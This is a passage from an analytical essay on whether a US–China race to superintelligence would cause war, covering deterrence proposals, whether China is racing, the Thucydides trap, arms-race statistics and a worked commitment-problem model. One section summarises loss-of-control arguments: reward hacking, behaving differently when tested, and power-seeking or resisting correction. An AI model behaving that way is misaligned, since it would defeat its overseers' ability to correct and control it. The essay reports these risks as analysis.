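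Rendall and colleagues have a more basic objection. They write that speculating about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power might be like gorillas pondering how humans could defeat them. Fearon anticipates this objection. He says that anyone who is free to credit AGI with whatever power they like can always defeat the defender, but that no policy would then make sense, including a race, because nobody could trust even their own government with an AGI that powerful. He admits that he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash a country's leaders, but doubts that nuclear strategy would be among the five most urgent problems in that case. His point about how to argue is fair, but it does not make the frightening possibilities any less likely.

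The argument is also less reassuring about Taiwan's safety than about that of the United States and China. Fearon expects AI to favour defenders in most conventional fighting, because attackers must cross open ground under improving surveillance. But he grants that better targeting could help China disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. He also thinks the risk of nuclear war rises the more both sides care about what is at stake, and gives Taiwan as an example.

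#### Slow armies

A new weapon changes the military balance only when armed forces can use it. Fearon points out that someone has to build factories to produce a brilliant design, then train units and settle thousands of small disputes inside large organisations. Mueller assumes that even after AGI arrived, major armed forces would need more than a few years to absorb it. Such delays would give a rival time to respond and less reason to attack in a panic.

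Ferguson (2026), in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, gives some evidence of slow military progress, though he is angry about it. In December 2025 the Pentagon published a plan to make 300,000 drones by 2027, which he puts at about a twentieth of Ukrainian production. The US Navy's first carrier-based drone was approved for limited production only in May 2026. China has enormous drone factories, but it has not fought a war since 1979 and lacks combat data to train military AI.

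Ferguson's essay is an opinion piece that argues for rapid rearmament, and its account of Ukraine counts against the comforting conclusion. Drone makers there work directly with front-line units and revise their products within weeks, so armed forces may be slow only in peacetime. If one great power learned to adopt AI as fast as Ukraine adapts its drones and the other did not, the balance between them could shift quickly even if their models were equally good.

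#### Would faster progress be safer?

In her essay in the RAND collection, Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is before AGI arrives, when governments know that something powerful is coming but cannot tell how close their rivals are. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba with little idea of each other's intentions. She therefore thinks that moving quickly through this period, though speed is usually seen as a danger, would leave fewer chances for a disastrous mistake.

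She also expects AGI to help once it exists. It could simulate how a rival would interpret a blockade, or trace the effects of sanctions on both economies. Governments and companies could run their own simulations but agree on common formats and tests, so that both sides would start from similar forecasts. She thinks they would take part out of self-interest and could keep their systems secret.

Kreps's argument depends on rivals being able to follow each other's progress through published test results, energy use and the size of their computing facilities. She concedes that an open country could lose out to a secretive one. A race gives both sides reasons to hide their progress, so moving faster may reduce openness, and her argument fails without it. Miles Brundage, writing in the same collection, adds that developers in a hurry cut corners on safety.

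The history Kreps cites also fits her case poorly. The United States had the atomic bomb from 1945 and the Soviet Union from 1949, so the wars and crises she mentions came after the technology had arrived. Making the relationship safer took years of experience and some negotiation. Kreps expects full AGI in 15 to 30 years, but Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If Brundage is closer to right, the ambiguous period will be short whatever governments do, and they will have very little time to build the shared simulations.

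#### Smaller wars

Even if the balance between the great powers is stable, they might still come into conflict. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) examines whether smaller wars could draw them in. It cites a count of 61 active conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the most since records began in 1946, and identifies three routes. Great powers could back opposite sides in a war and lose control of it. Many small wars together could spread disinformation and unsettle alliances. Armed forces could also use these wars to test AI weapons, which would speed up the arms race.

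For the direct route, Kempkey and colleagues multiply four quantities: how often small wars occur, how often great powers join opposite sides, how often this creates pressure to escalate, and how often attempts to de-escalate fail. The Cold War produced many proxy wars but no direct great-power war, which they attribute to crisis management that sometimes only just succeeded. Leaders had hours to decide, could talk to each other, and could deny what their clients were doing. AI could weaken some of these conditions by speeding up decisions and making involvement harder to deny, although it might also improve crisis management.

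They conclude that more small wars would probably make great-power war more likely, but they do not estimate by how much, and they warn that their judgements about the direction of the effect do not imply that it is large. Their formula shows why the size is so uncertain. Suppose, only for illustration, that great powers take opposite sides in one in ten of those 61 conflicts in a given year, that one in twenty of those cases produces serious pressure to escalate, and that efforts to calm it fail one time in a hundred. The expected number of great-power wars is then 61 × 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.01, or about 0.003 a year. If AI doubled each of the last three figures, the expected number would rise eightfold, to about 0.024 a year. Nobody can measure such changes, though they could turn a negligible risk into a serious one.

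### How the arguments conflict

No government could follow all of Delaney's recommendations at once. For readers who prefer an American lead, they include hardening data centres, spreading training across many sites and promising severe retaliation for sabotage. For readers who prefer MAIM, he recommends building data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people, and stopping short of the highest level of cybersecurity so that rivals can see inside. The two sets of advice conflict because China's ability to wreck American AI is a threat to peace under the first policy, whereas MAIM depends on that ability to keep the peace.

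A mixture of the two might be worse than either. Protecting data centres takes years, and rivals would notice. If China relied on being able to sabotage American projects and saw that ability disappearing, it would have only a limited time to use it. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore advise states not to harden their projects in ways that others could see as a drastic escalation.

If Fearon is right, much of this is unnecessary. A rival's AGI would not threaten a nuclear power's survival, so that power would have no good reason to bomb it and little reason to run large risks to be first. His view also conflicts with that of Kreps, who hopes that AGI will forecast how crises might escalate. Fearon thinks that no machine could predict whether the United States and China will be at war in 2028, because too much depends on complicated events that nobody can observe. He grants that AI might improve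 estimates of probability, but leaders would have too few real cases to tell a better forecast from a misleading one.

Kreps and the defenders of MAIM agree that rivals should be able to see each other's progress. But Kreps wants development to move quickly through the uncertain period, while MAIM is meant to slow it down.

These disagreements matter because the two governments may believe different theories. MAIM can deter only leaders who take superintelligence seriously, and leaders will find Fearon's argument reassuring only if they doubt that superintelligence would be decisive. Chinese leaders might take American talk of winning literally and conclude that they had to act. American leaders might assume that no nuclear power would attack another over software, and so leave their data centres unprotected and never discuss with Beijing what would provoke an attack.

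## The case that the race is a choice

A third group of writers puts even more weight on what leaders believe. They think that the United States and China will race to superintelligence only if their governments decide to, and that people who call the race inevitable make it more likely. This view combines the claim that racing is a bad policy with the claim that states are free to reject it. The first could be true even if the second is false, since governments can be trapped in a contest that harms them all.

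### Losing, fighting and losing control

Rendall and colleagues argue against racing because a country that races could lose the race, set off a war, or lose control of the AI it builds.

At most one country can win a race for a decisive strategic advantage, and nobody can guarantee that it will be the United States. On its own this is a weak argument against racing, because a country that stays out may lose too. The argument is stronger if American racing brings China in. Rendall and colleagues think China may not be racing now but could feel compelled to start if the idea of a race takes hold.

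Besides shorter decision times and the fear of a shift in power, Rendall and colleagues see a risk that a government will enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival has already broken into its computer systems. The routines the superpowers developed during the Cold War also have no counterpart yet for AI more capable than its makers.

Loss of control has no close parallel in earlier arms races, because weapons such as battleships could not pursue aims of their own. Developers train AI systems partly by rewarding the behaviour they want. The systems sometimes find unintended ways to earn the reward, and even when they behave well, their developers mostly cannot tell why. A system could therefore behave well in training and differently in use, especially as the most advanced systems can often detect when they are being tested. More resources help with almost any goal, and a system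 cannot achieve anything once it is switched off. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would thus have reason to gather power and resist correction, even without any malice towards people.

Rendall and colleagues do not treat this as certain. They cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, in which 40 per cent gave at least even odds that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043, though not necessarily that it would escape control.

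A race would make the problem worse by taking time and money away from safety research, encouraging secrecy, and making it harder for American and Chinese researchers to work on safety together. The least cautious developer might also decide the outcome for everyone. Suppose ten developers each have a 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system safe. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent.

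Aschenbrenner saw the safety problem as a reason to race, because a country with a large enough lead could use part of it to make its systems safe. Rendall and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the country's government wanted it to. In their view, the Trump administration has pursued "global AI dominance" but shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would do what its makers intended.

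### A prize that defeats the race

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) accept, for the sake of argument, two of the assumptions behind the case for racing. The first is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. The second is that governments know this and put their own survival first. The advantage would be decisive only if AI improved in a sudden leap and could defeat a rival's nuclear deterrent.

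On those assumptions, an American project would give China a motive for preventive war, which it might hope to keep small by using only cyberattacks or conventional weapons. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about a race to advanced AI in which the states that fell behind regularly turned to direct military conflict. War games show what players find plausible, but not what governments would do.

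Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of war, and they find a flaw in each:

- China might not yet understand what superintelligence could do. But then the United States would have no rival to race against.
- The United States might hide its progress. But a project of this size would be visible in its energy use, its supply chains and the activity of its researchers, and even the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union.
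- China might expect to win. But then the race would have to be so close that the leader had no time to spare for safety.

Espionage adds to the difficulty. If China can steal American research, the United States pays for its rival's progress, and if China cannot steal it, China has more reason to attack.

Winning the race would also be dangerous. A leap in AI large enough to give one country a decisive advantage would leave little time to work out how to control the system, and losing control of a system able to defeat any army would be especially dangerous. If its owners kept control, they would have the same advantage over their own country as over China. Katzke and Futerman think this would make a coup far more likely, so an American victory could destroy the democracy that supporters of the race want to protect. If AI improves gradually instead, rivals can keep up, which removes the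 main reason to race.

This is a strong reply to anyone who wants superintelligence only for security. It is weaker against a government that wants dominance, as offensive realists expect of great powers. Katzke and Futerman also dismiss the case of an unaware rival too quickly. Aschenbrenner expected China's leaders to wake up to AGI later, and a government that agreed with him might hurry to finish before they did. (Hurrying is also a good way to wake them.)

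States might also race for smaller advantages. Katzke and Futerman treat a general lead in technology as a separate aim, which the United States could pursue without racing to superintelligence. In practice, the same companies would pursue both in the same data centres, and China would have trouble telling the two aims apart.

### Who spreads the story of a race

American fears of losing an AI race date from 2017, when China's government published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. That same year, in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh looked for ways to describe AI development that would encourage cooperation instead. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, has since traced how the idea of a race spread. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* draws on a paper he co-wrote and gives many examples.

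In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would leave America behind Chinese competitors. In 2024 a website financed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told Californians that a bill requiring safety tests for powerful models would "let China take the lead on AI". In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, whose company sold AI services to the Pentagon, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling President Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". Later that year Wang argued against an AGI Manhattan Project in the paper he wrote with Hendrycks and Schmidt.

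Companies also use the story of a race to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic wants tight controls on chip exports so that China does not build powerful AI first, while Nvidia argues that America wins by selling its technology to the world. Some of these companies probably chose their policy before they had this argument for it.

Rendall and colleagues quote Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that American actors "almost entirely constructed and promoted" the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence and lasting dominance. They compare the technology industry to earlier interest groups that had privileged information and exaggerated foreign threats. But a company that profits from fear of China would talk about a race whether or not there was one, so its lobbying is poor evidence either way, and only evidence about China can settle the question.

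The rhetoric can have effects even if it is wrong. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House published its AI plan in July 2025. A Chinese participant at one meeting there said the plan's opening line, about a race for "global dominance", made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a similar policy spiral, in which the United States tightens its controls and a cornered China looks for leverage elsewhere, perhaps around Taiwan. The damage has limits, since the two governments still agreed to talk about AI in 2026.

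### An arms race or a competition in adoption

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, accepts that the two countries are rivals, but he wrote in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that there was no AI arms race. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez in October 2025, he pointed out that AI accounts for only about 1 per cent of the American defence budget. He calls the rivalry an "adoption competition" rather than an arms race. Armed forces gained more from working out how to use tanks and aircraft than from having them first, and he expects the same of AI.

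A small budget can still be part of an arms race if it is growing unusually fast. According to Transformer, the Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, or about 31 per cent a year. That is fast, but it started from a low base, and growth alone does not show that the two countries were responding to each other.

Adding commercial spending would make the figure far larger but no clearer. *AI and Arms Races*, from the Center for European Policy Analysis, warns that there are enough statistics about AI to support any story.

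Competition to adopt AI could still transform the balance of power. Scharre compares AI to the industrial revolution in an extract published by his think tank, CNAS (2021). In 1790 Europe produced about a quarter of the world's manufactured goods and China about a third. By 1900 Europe's share was 62 per cent and China's was 6, and by 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled over 80 per cent of the world's land. If AI worked like this, the slower country would have decades to respond and would never face an obvious last chance to attack, but it could still end up too weak to resist its rival.

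A commentary for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, also doubts that the race has a finish line. It argues that unless superintelligence gave the United States a decisive advantage immediately, the country would probably lose its monopoly on it, as it did with the atomic bomb.

Scharre thinks the label "arms race" can itself do harm. In 2021 he warned that military competitors who believed they were in an arms race might cut corners on testing and deploy unsafe systems. He also worries about an arms race in speed, in which each side hands more decisions to machines because the other has done so. Such a race would fit the usual meaning of the term quite well, even if it cost very little.

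### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

Rendall and colleagues say that China does not yet appear to be racing to superintelligence, at least in public. China's published plans support this. The AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive national AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, as Transformer points out. It aims to spread AI through the economy, most urgently to increase growth and cope with demographic problems. The five-year plan of March 2026 mentions AGI, but commits only to "explore development paths" towards it. The usual Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", so the term may not mean a machine that matches humans.

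*China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, a 2025 article by Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke in The Wire China, found no sign of a major investment in an AGI Manhattan Project and reported that most of China's influential policy advisers did not think AGI was imminent. Zhipu, a leading Chinese developer, had raised about $2 billion by the time of Transformer's article, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

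Transformer adds that China's government has made no concerted effort to centralise the country's computing power, which a serious state programme would need. But the American government hasn't either, so if this shows that China is not racing, it shows the same about the United States. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke come close to accepting this, since they think the race to AGI is between American companies. Chinese companies could join that race without a state programme, and the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI.

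Some official statements sound more competitive. *Beware the hubris of an AI narrative* (Wong, 2025) quotes a Chinese state news report that Xi called on the country in April 2025 to "secure a competitive edge in AI". Xi did not name the United States, and a competitive edge could mean better factory robots. Rendall and colleagues also cite an October 2025 NBC News report with the headline that China was "starting to talk about AI superintelligence".

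It is hard to tell whether China is unwilling to race or unable to. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, an AI safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that betting everything on AGI and ever more computing power would not make sense for Chinese laboratories, because they have fewer advanced chips and less money. This explanation suggests that China might start racing if it had more chips. American export controls may therefore partly explain China's apparent restraint.

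China could also overtake the United States without trying to build superintelligence. Its best models are only months behind, so an American pause of a year could be enough. There is no public evidence of a Chinese state programme to reach superintelligence first, but this does not show that China would let the United States have it alone.

### Planning for the worst

A leader cannot see a rival's intentions, and intentions can change. If superintelligence might be decisive, an American president who wrongly believed that China was not racing could lose everything. American officials already argue this way. Vice President Vance warned that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", according to the national security site Lawfare. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Imperfectly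 aligned AI does not fully share human aims.

Katzke and Futerman illustrate the objection with numbers. Suppose the US government is about to build a superintelligence and puts the chance of losing control of it at 10 per cent. If it holds back, it thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build one, which it considers as bad as losing control. A government that cares most about its own survival will then go ahead, even though this also risks everyone else's survival.

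But a leader who plans for the worst should also plan for an attack on the project, which these figures leave out. If going ahead also carried more than about an 11 per cent chance of an equally disastrous war, the total risk would exceed 20 per cent and holding back would be safer. The 20 per cent might also rise if American racing frightened China, or fall if both countries agreed to hold back. If Washington thought the chance of a Chinese superintelligence was below 10 per cent, it would do better to wait even with no risk of war.

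Katzke and Futerman think the estimate could fall that far. They argue that if both countries fear the consequences of a race, each will prefer to hold back as long as it believes the other will. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, also argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. Neither country needs to be certain that the other is holding back, and China could not easily hide the huge data centres that a superintelligence project would need. But seeing a data centre would not show what it was used for. China could say, truthfully or not, that it only ran chatbots, and a cautious president might not be reassured.

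Some useful steps require no trust. Rendall and colleagues suggest that a country could do safety research by itself and give the results to its rivals, because no state gains when a rival loses control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which make it harder to use a nuclear weapon without authorization. Rendall and colleagues are less hopeful about permanent restraint, because they expect better algorithms to eventually make it possible to build superintelligence on widely available hardware. If so, governments can choose to delay it and prepare for it, but perhaps not to prevent it.

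The three views of the race differ on whether AI could make one country dominant, whether its rivals would fight to prevent it, and whether governments can learn enough about each other to hold back. Earlier rivalries offer some evidence, because leaders have often had to guess what a rising power would do with its new strength.

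## Whether rising powers and arms races lead to war

Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, and his colleagues looked for every case since 1500 in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one. They found sixteen, twelve of which ended in war. Allison calls the danger the Thucydides trap, after the Greek historian who wrote that the rise of Athens, and the fear it caused in Sparta, made war inevitable. His book *Destined for War* (2017) applied the idea to the United States and China.

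### How Allison counted

Allison directed Harvard's Belfer Center when he wrote the book. According to the Belfer Center's *Resources and Methodology*, his team read broad histories of the period and noted every case the historians described as competition between a major rising power and a major ruling power. Where accounts of a case differed significantly, the team followed *The New Cambridge Modern History*, a standard reference work.

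The supposed cause in each case is a rapid shift in the balance of power between a ruling state and a rival that could displace it, either in a region or in a domain such as control of the seas. The outcome is war, which the Belfer Center team defines as military conflict that kills at least 1,000 people a year. That threshold is easy to check, but it is much harder to determine which state was rising and how fast. The team concedes that scholars have no agreed measure of national power, so it mostly relied on historians' judgments.

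The Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File* describes each rivalry. In the 1490s Spain and Portugal nearly fought over the lands Columbus had reached. They agreed on a dividing line in 1494, partly because neither could afford a war and both crowns feared excommunication by the pope. The other three peaceful cases are the United States' rise past Britain, the Cold War, and Germany's rise within Europe since the 1990s. The wars include both world wars and those between France and the Hapsburgs in the sixteenth century.

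These wars started in different ways. In the 1520s the ruling power, France, moved first by pushing its allies to invade Hapsburg lands. In 1941 the rising power, Japan, attacked the United States after an American embargo cut off its oil. In 1914 Germany was rising relative to Britain but feared decline relative to Russia, whose army looked likely to outnumber Germany's by three to one in 1917. French money had also paid for railways that would let Russia mobilise in two weeks, rather than the six assumed in Germany's war plan. Many German leaders therefore wanted to fight Russia while they could still win.

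Allison does not claim that war between the United States and China is inevitable. The Progressive Policy Institute's *The Thucydides Trap, Updated* (2016) quotes his warning that leaders who let structural pressures drive them to war "will not be able to hide behind a cloak of inevitability". But he also wrote in The Atlantic that, judging by the historical record, war was "more likely than not". Readers mostly remember the second statement, or just the figure of twelve wars in sixteen cases.

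### What sixteen cases can show

Hanania (2021), in *Graham Allison and the Thucydides Trap Myth*, argues that the sixteen cases are not a fair test, but accepts that the count of wars would pass a conventional statistical test. If war and peace were equally likely whenever a rising power challenged a ruling one, twelve or more wars in sixteen cases would happen only about 4 per cent of the time.

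Hanania first objects that nobody else could apply Allison's definitions and arrive at the same list of cases. A "rapid" shift might take two years or several decades. Allison counts Germany's rise since the 1990s as a challenge to Britain and France, although all three are allies, but does not count the American replacement of France as the main outside power in Indochina. The project's website lists fourteen more cases that might qualify, only seven of which ended in war. Adding them would give 19 wars in 30 cases, or 63 per cent, and a fair coin would give at least 19 heads in 30 tosses about one time in ten. Hanania also finds only one war among the seven cases, from both lists, that date from the second half of the twentieth century or later.

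Allison's sixteen cases also share many participants, so they contain less information than sixteen unrelated cases would. Three of the first four involve the Hapsburgs, and two of the twelve wars are parts of the Second World War.

The Belfer Center says its list avoids selection bias because the team tried to include every case, not just a sample. This defence works only if cases were included regardless of how they ended. But historians write a great deal about rivalries that led to war, and they may not describe a rising power that nobody resisted as a challenger. Hanania compares the method to picking the most aggressive people in a bar, counting how often they fight, and drawing conclusions about strong people in general. If China had grown rich without becoming more assertive, as Japan did after 1945, it would not be on the list.

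That is a good reason to doubt that economic growth by itself leads to war. It is less reassuring about the United States and China, which are already rivals. The greater problem with comparing them to past rivals is how much the world has changed. When Spain and Portugal were rivals, there were no nuclear weapons, satellites or telephone lines between capitals. Both of Allison's cases that began after 1945 ended peacefully. Two cases prove little, but they resemble the present much more closely than the other fourteen.

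Decades before Allison, in 1958, A.F.K. Organski proposed what scholars now call power transition theory, which holds that war is most likely when a dissatisfied challenger comes close to matching the dominant state. Steve Chan, a political scientist at the University of Colorado, criticised both Organski's theory and Allison's in a 2020 book. In DiCicco, Chong and colleagues' *Roundtable XII-2* (2020), a discussion of the book, Jack Levy agrees with Chan that great-power wars have often happened without a power transition, and that some transitions have been peaceful. But he points out that a transition could still make war much more likely.

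Levy focuses on who would start such a war. Organski expected the challenger to attack before it had overtaken the dominant state. Levy finds this puzzling, because the challenger would probably lose an early war and would grow stronger by waiting. The dominant state can see this too, so it has more reason to fight early. Later research by Organski's students has not settled whether such wars tend to come before or after the challenger overtakes the dominant state.

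According to power transition theory, Britain and the United States stayed at peace around 1900 because the Americans were broadly satisfied with the order Britain had built and wanted a bigger share of its benefits. But DiCicco and colleagues show that this idea is hard to use for prediction. Researchers have tried to measure a state's satisfaction by its choice of allies or by what it pays to borrow money, and they have not agreed on either. Without an agreed measure, they may be tempted to conclude afterwards that a state that did not fight must have been satisfied.

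Allison's critics also dispute his reading of Thucydides. Platias and Trigkas, in *Unravelling the Thucydides' Trap*, complain that people have long found in the Greek text whatever they already believed. In *The Folly of the Thucydides Trap*, Miles Yu, who directs the China Center at the Hudson Institute, a conservative American think tank, argues that Thucydides stressed fear, miscalculation, alliances and poor leadership rather than a law about rising powers. Yu adds that Sparta, the established power, won. That might encourage an established power today, but it isn't evidence of how likely war was in the first place. Even if everyone agreed about what Thucydides meant, he described only one war between Greek city-states, so Allison's argument would still depend on the other evidence.

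### Xi's question to Trump

On 14 May 2026, at a summit in Beijing, President Xi Jinping asked President Trump whether their countries could "overcome the 'Thucydides Trap'" and find a new model for relations between great powers. The Harvard Kennedy School, where Allison teaches, pointed out that Xi had used the phrase before. In Seattle in 2015, he said there was no such thing. In October 2023, he told a group of American senators that the trap was "not inevitable", suggesting that it might exist. Pekingnology's *Xi Jinping on the Thucydides Trap* notes that Beijing once dismissed the idea as "hearsay, paranoid or self-imposed bias".

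In *Why China Weaponized the Thucydides Trap*, Jeff Smith and Allen Zhang (2026) of the Heritage Foundation, another conservative think tank, suggest two reasons for the change. The phrase reminds people that China is the rising power, and it implies that the nervous established power will be to blame for any war. Smith and Zhang think Americans should reject the idea. They point out that the United States produces about 25 per cent of the world's output, the same share as in 1996, so it is not in steep decline, and that India is also rising fast but frightens far fewer governments. They conclude that other countries fear China largely for what it does, such as putting military bases on disputed islands.

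The comparison with India is a fair objection to any theory that power alone produces fear, though it does not show that the United States would be equally wary of an aggressive but weak China. In Yu's more ideological reading, Xi likes the idea of the Thucydides trap because Marxism teaches him that capitalism must collapse. That is hard to reconcile with Xi's years of denying that the trap existed.

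Xi probably also meant his question as a warning. A spokeswoman for China's foreign ministry wrote the same day that he had called Taiwan the most important issue between the two countries and had said mishandling it could lead to "clashes and even conflicts". Because he made conflict depend on how Taiwan is handled, his remark suggests that he doesn't think war is inevitable.

Yu blames Beijing for the rivalry, while Steve Chan thinks Washington has been more aggressive and should give way on some disputes, including Taiwan. They agree on very little, but both worry that talk of a trap could help cause a war, because leaders who expect war will prepare for it and see their rival's preparations as proof that it is coming. Nobody has measured how strong this effect is, though it would be odd if leaders on both sides used the phrase for years without it affecting how they interpret each other's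 actions.

### Arms races and war

Researchers have tested arms races separately from shifts in power, with more cases and better statistics. Wallace (1979), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, examined which of 99 serious disputes between major powers became wars. For each country, he fitted a smooth curve to its military spending and calculated how fast that spending was growing before the dispute. He multiplied the two countries' growth rates and treated a high product as a sign of an arms race. Of the 28 disputes that followed an arms race, 23 became wars (82 per cent), compared with three of the other 71 (4 per cent).

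Wallace's finding, unusually stark for political science, did not hold up. One weakness is that he multiplied the two countries' rates of spending growth, so a pair growing at 32 and 2 per cent a year scores the same as a pair both growing at 8 per cent, although only the second pair is racing. Critics also objected that he had split the two world wars into many separate disputes between pairs of countries, so most of the wars he counted came from just two conflicts.

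Diehl (1983), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, repeated the test on major-power disputes from 1816 to 1970 with different coding and a different index. Only 25 per cent of the disputes that followed a mutual build-up became wars, and almost 77 per cent of the wars had no such build-up before them. Diehl found no apparent relationship between arms races and escalation.

Diehl's second figure doesn't show that build-ups are safe, just as the fact that most car crashes involve sober drivers doesn't show that drunk driving is safe. The relevant comparison is between how often disputes became wars after a build-up and how often they did otherwise. One in four disputes that followed a build-up became wars, compared with about one in seven of all the disputes in his data. But only about a dozen disputes followed a build-up, and chance alone would produce a gap of that size roughly three times in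 ten.

In *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* (1997), Susan Sample tried to resolve the disagreement by running the same test with several measures of arms races and several lists of disputes. The relationship between arms races and escalation to war was positive and statistically significant in every combination, even when she left out the most controversial cases from the world wars. In one of her tests, 14 of the 53 disputes that followed an arms race became wars (26 per cent), against 17 of the other 204 (8 per cent). A gap that large would almost never arise by chance, but it is far smaller than the one Wallace found.

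All these studies start from disputes, so they would miss any arms race that frightened both sides into avoiding disputes altogether. *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles* (Gibler, Rider and Hutchison, 2005) dealt with this by looking for arms races among long-standing rivals whether or not a dispute followed. It found that arms races made both disputes and wars more likely, which is evidence against the old advice to prepare for war if you want peace, at least for conventional weapons.

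Arms races could be correlated with war without causing it, because states that hate each other are more likely both to build weapons and to fight. As an invented example, suppose that 30 per cent of 100 disputes between bitter enemies become wars, and 5 per cent of 100 disputes between milder rivals do. Suppose also that 80 of the bitter disputes and 20 of the mild ones follow an arms race, but that weapons have no effect on either percentage. Then 25 of the 100 disputes that follow an arms race become wars, compared with 10 of the 100 that do not.

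- After an arms race, there are 80 × 0.30 + 20 × 0.05 = 25 wars in 100 disputes.
- Without one, there are 20 × 0.30 + 80 × 0.05 = 10 wars in 100 disputes.

Disputes that follow an arms race become wars two and a half times as often as other disputes, even though the arms races have no effect on whether war breaks out. This gap is a little smaller than the one Sample found.

There is some reason to think this happens in practice. Toby Rider found in *Uncertainty, salient stakes, and the causes of conventional arms races* (2013) that arms races are most likely where states are already competing over something important to them. The 2005 study of rivals reduces this problem by comparing rivals with other rivals, but doesn't remove it, because some rivals are much more hostile than others. In *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate* (1998), Crescenzi and Diehl responded to Sample by asking for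 tests that could distinguish a direct effect of arms races on war from an indirect or spurious one. An indirect effect is quite plausible. For example, an arms race might strengthen politicians who favour confrontation, and they might then handle a crisis badly.

The difference matters for policy because a treaty that limits weapons should reduce the risk of war if arms races cause wars, but would not address the underlying cause if hostility produces both. Even in the second case, an arms race would be a useful warning. Wallace was confident only that arms races were "at the very least" an early sign of danger, though he thought they might also play a central part in escalation.

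The implications of these results for AI are unclear. Most spending on AI is commercial, so it would barely register in the indices of military spending used in this research, although the wider growth of American and Chinese armed forces would. The historical rates also apply only to disputes that have already become serious, so they cannot be used to estimate how often the United States and China will have one.

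### Why a weakening state might choose to fight

James Fearon's 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War* addressed a question that statistics cannot answer, which is why two governments would fight when a deal would leave both better off. Part of his explanation was the commitment problem, in which a state that is about to become much stronger cannot credibly promise to keep today's bargain. A simplified version of his argument, with invented numbers, shows when this problem leads to war.

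Two states dispute a territory that yields 1 a year to whoever holds it. Both value each year's yield at 0.9 of the previous year's, so holding the territory forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Whoever wins a war keeps the whole territory forever. The rising state has a 0.5 chance of winning a war this year and a 0.8 chance in any later year. Each year the rising state offers the declining state a share of that year's yield, and the declining state either accepts or goes to war.

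The declining state can work out what to do in three steps:

1. If it fights now, it wins half the time, so it expects 0.5 × 10 = 5, minus whatever the war costs it. Call that cost c.
2. If it waits until next year, fighting will be worth only 0.2 × 10 = 2, minus c. The rising state knows this and will offer just enough to match it. If c is 2 or more, fighting will be worth nothing or less, and the rising state can offer nothing at all.
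3. The most that the rising state can give it this year is the whole yield, which is 1. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1 + 0.9 × (2 − c) if c is below 2, and at most 1 if c is higher.

It then compares the first step with the third. If c is below 2, fighting is always better. If c is between 2 and 4, fighting is worth more than 1 and waiting is worth at most 1, so the declining state fights. If c is above 4, fighting is worth less than 1, and the state accepts an offer. Its losses from waiting are limited, because however weak it becomes, the rising state cannot offer it less than nothing.

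The table gives each choice's value to the declining state at three costs and adds a case in which the rising state's chance of winning goes up only to 0.55.

| Cost of war to the declining state | Fight now | Wait, if the rival's chance rises to 0.8 | Wait, if it rises to 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1.9 | 4.15 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 2.35 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In the middle row, with a rise to 0.8, both states would do better with a lasting deal than with a war. A permanent share of 0.3 a year would be worth 3 to the declining state, more than the 2 it expects from fighting. The rising state would keep 7, more than the 5 it could expect from a war even if it lost nothing by fighting. Yet the declining state turns the deal down, because next year its rival could cut the share to zero and the declining state would be too weak to resist. The deal fails even though neither government has misunderstood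 anything or wants a war for its own sake.

If the rising state's chance of winning rises to 0.55, the declining state never fights. Next year the declining state will still have a 0.45 chance of winning, so fighting then will be worth 4.5 − c. Waiting is worth up to 1 + 0.9 × (4.5 − c) = 5.05 − 0.9c, which is always more than the 5 − c it would get by fighting now. (If c is above 4.5, waiting is worth up to 1 and fighting now is worth less than 0.5, so the declining state still waits.) The rising state can use this year's yield to compensate the declining state for a small loss of power, but not for a large one.

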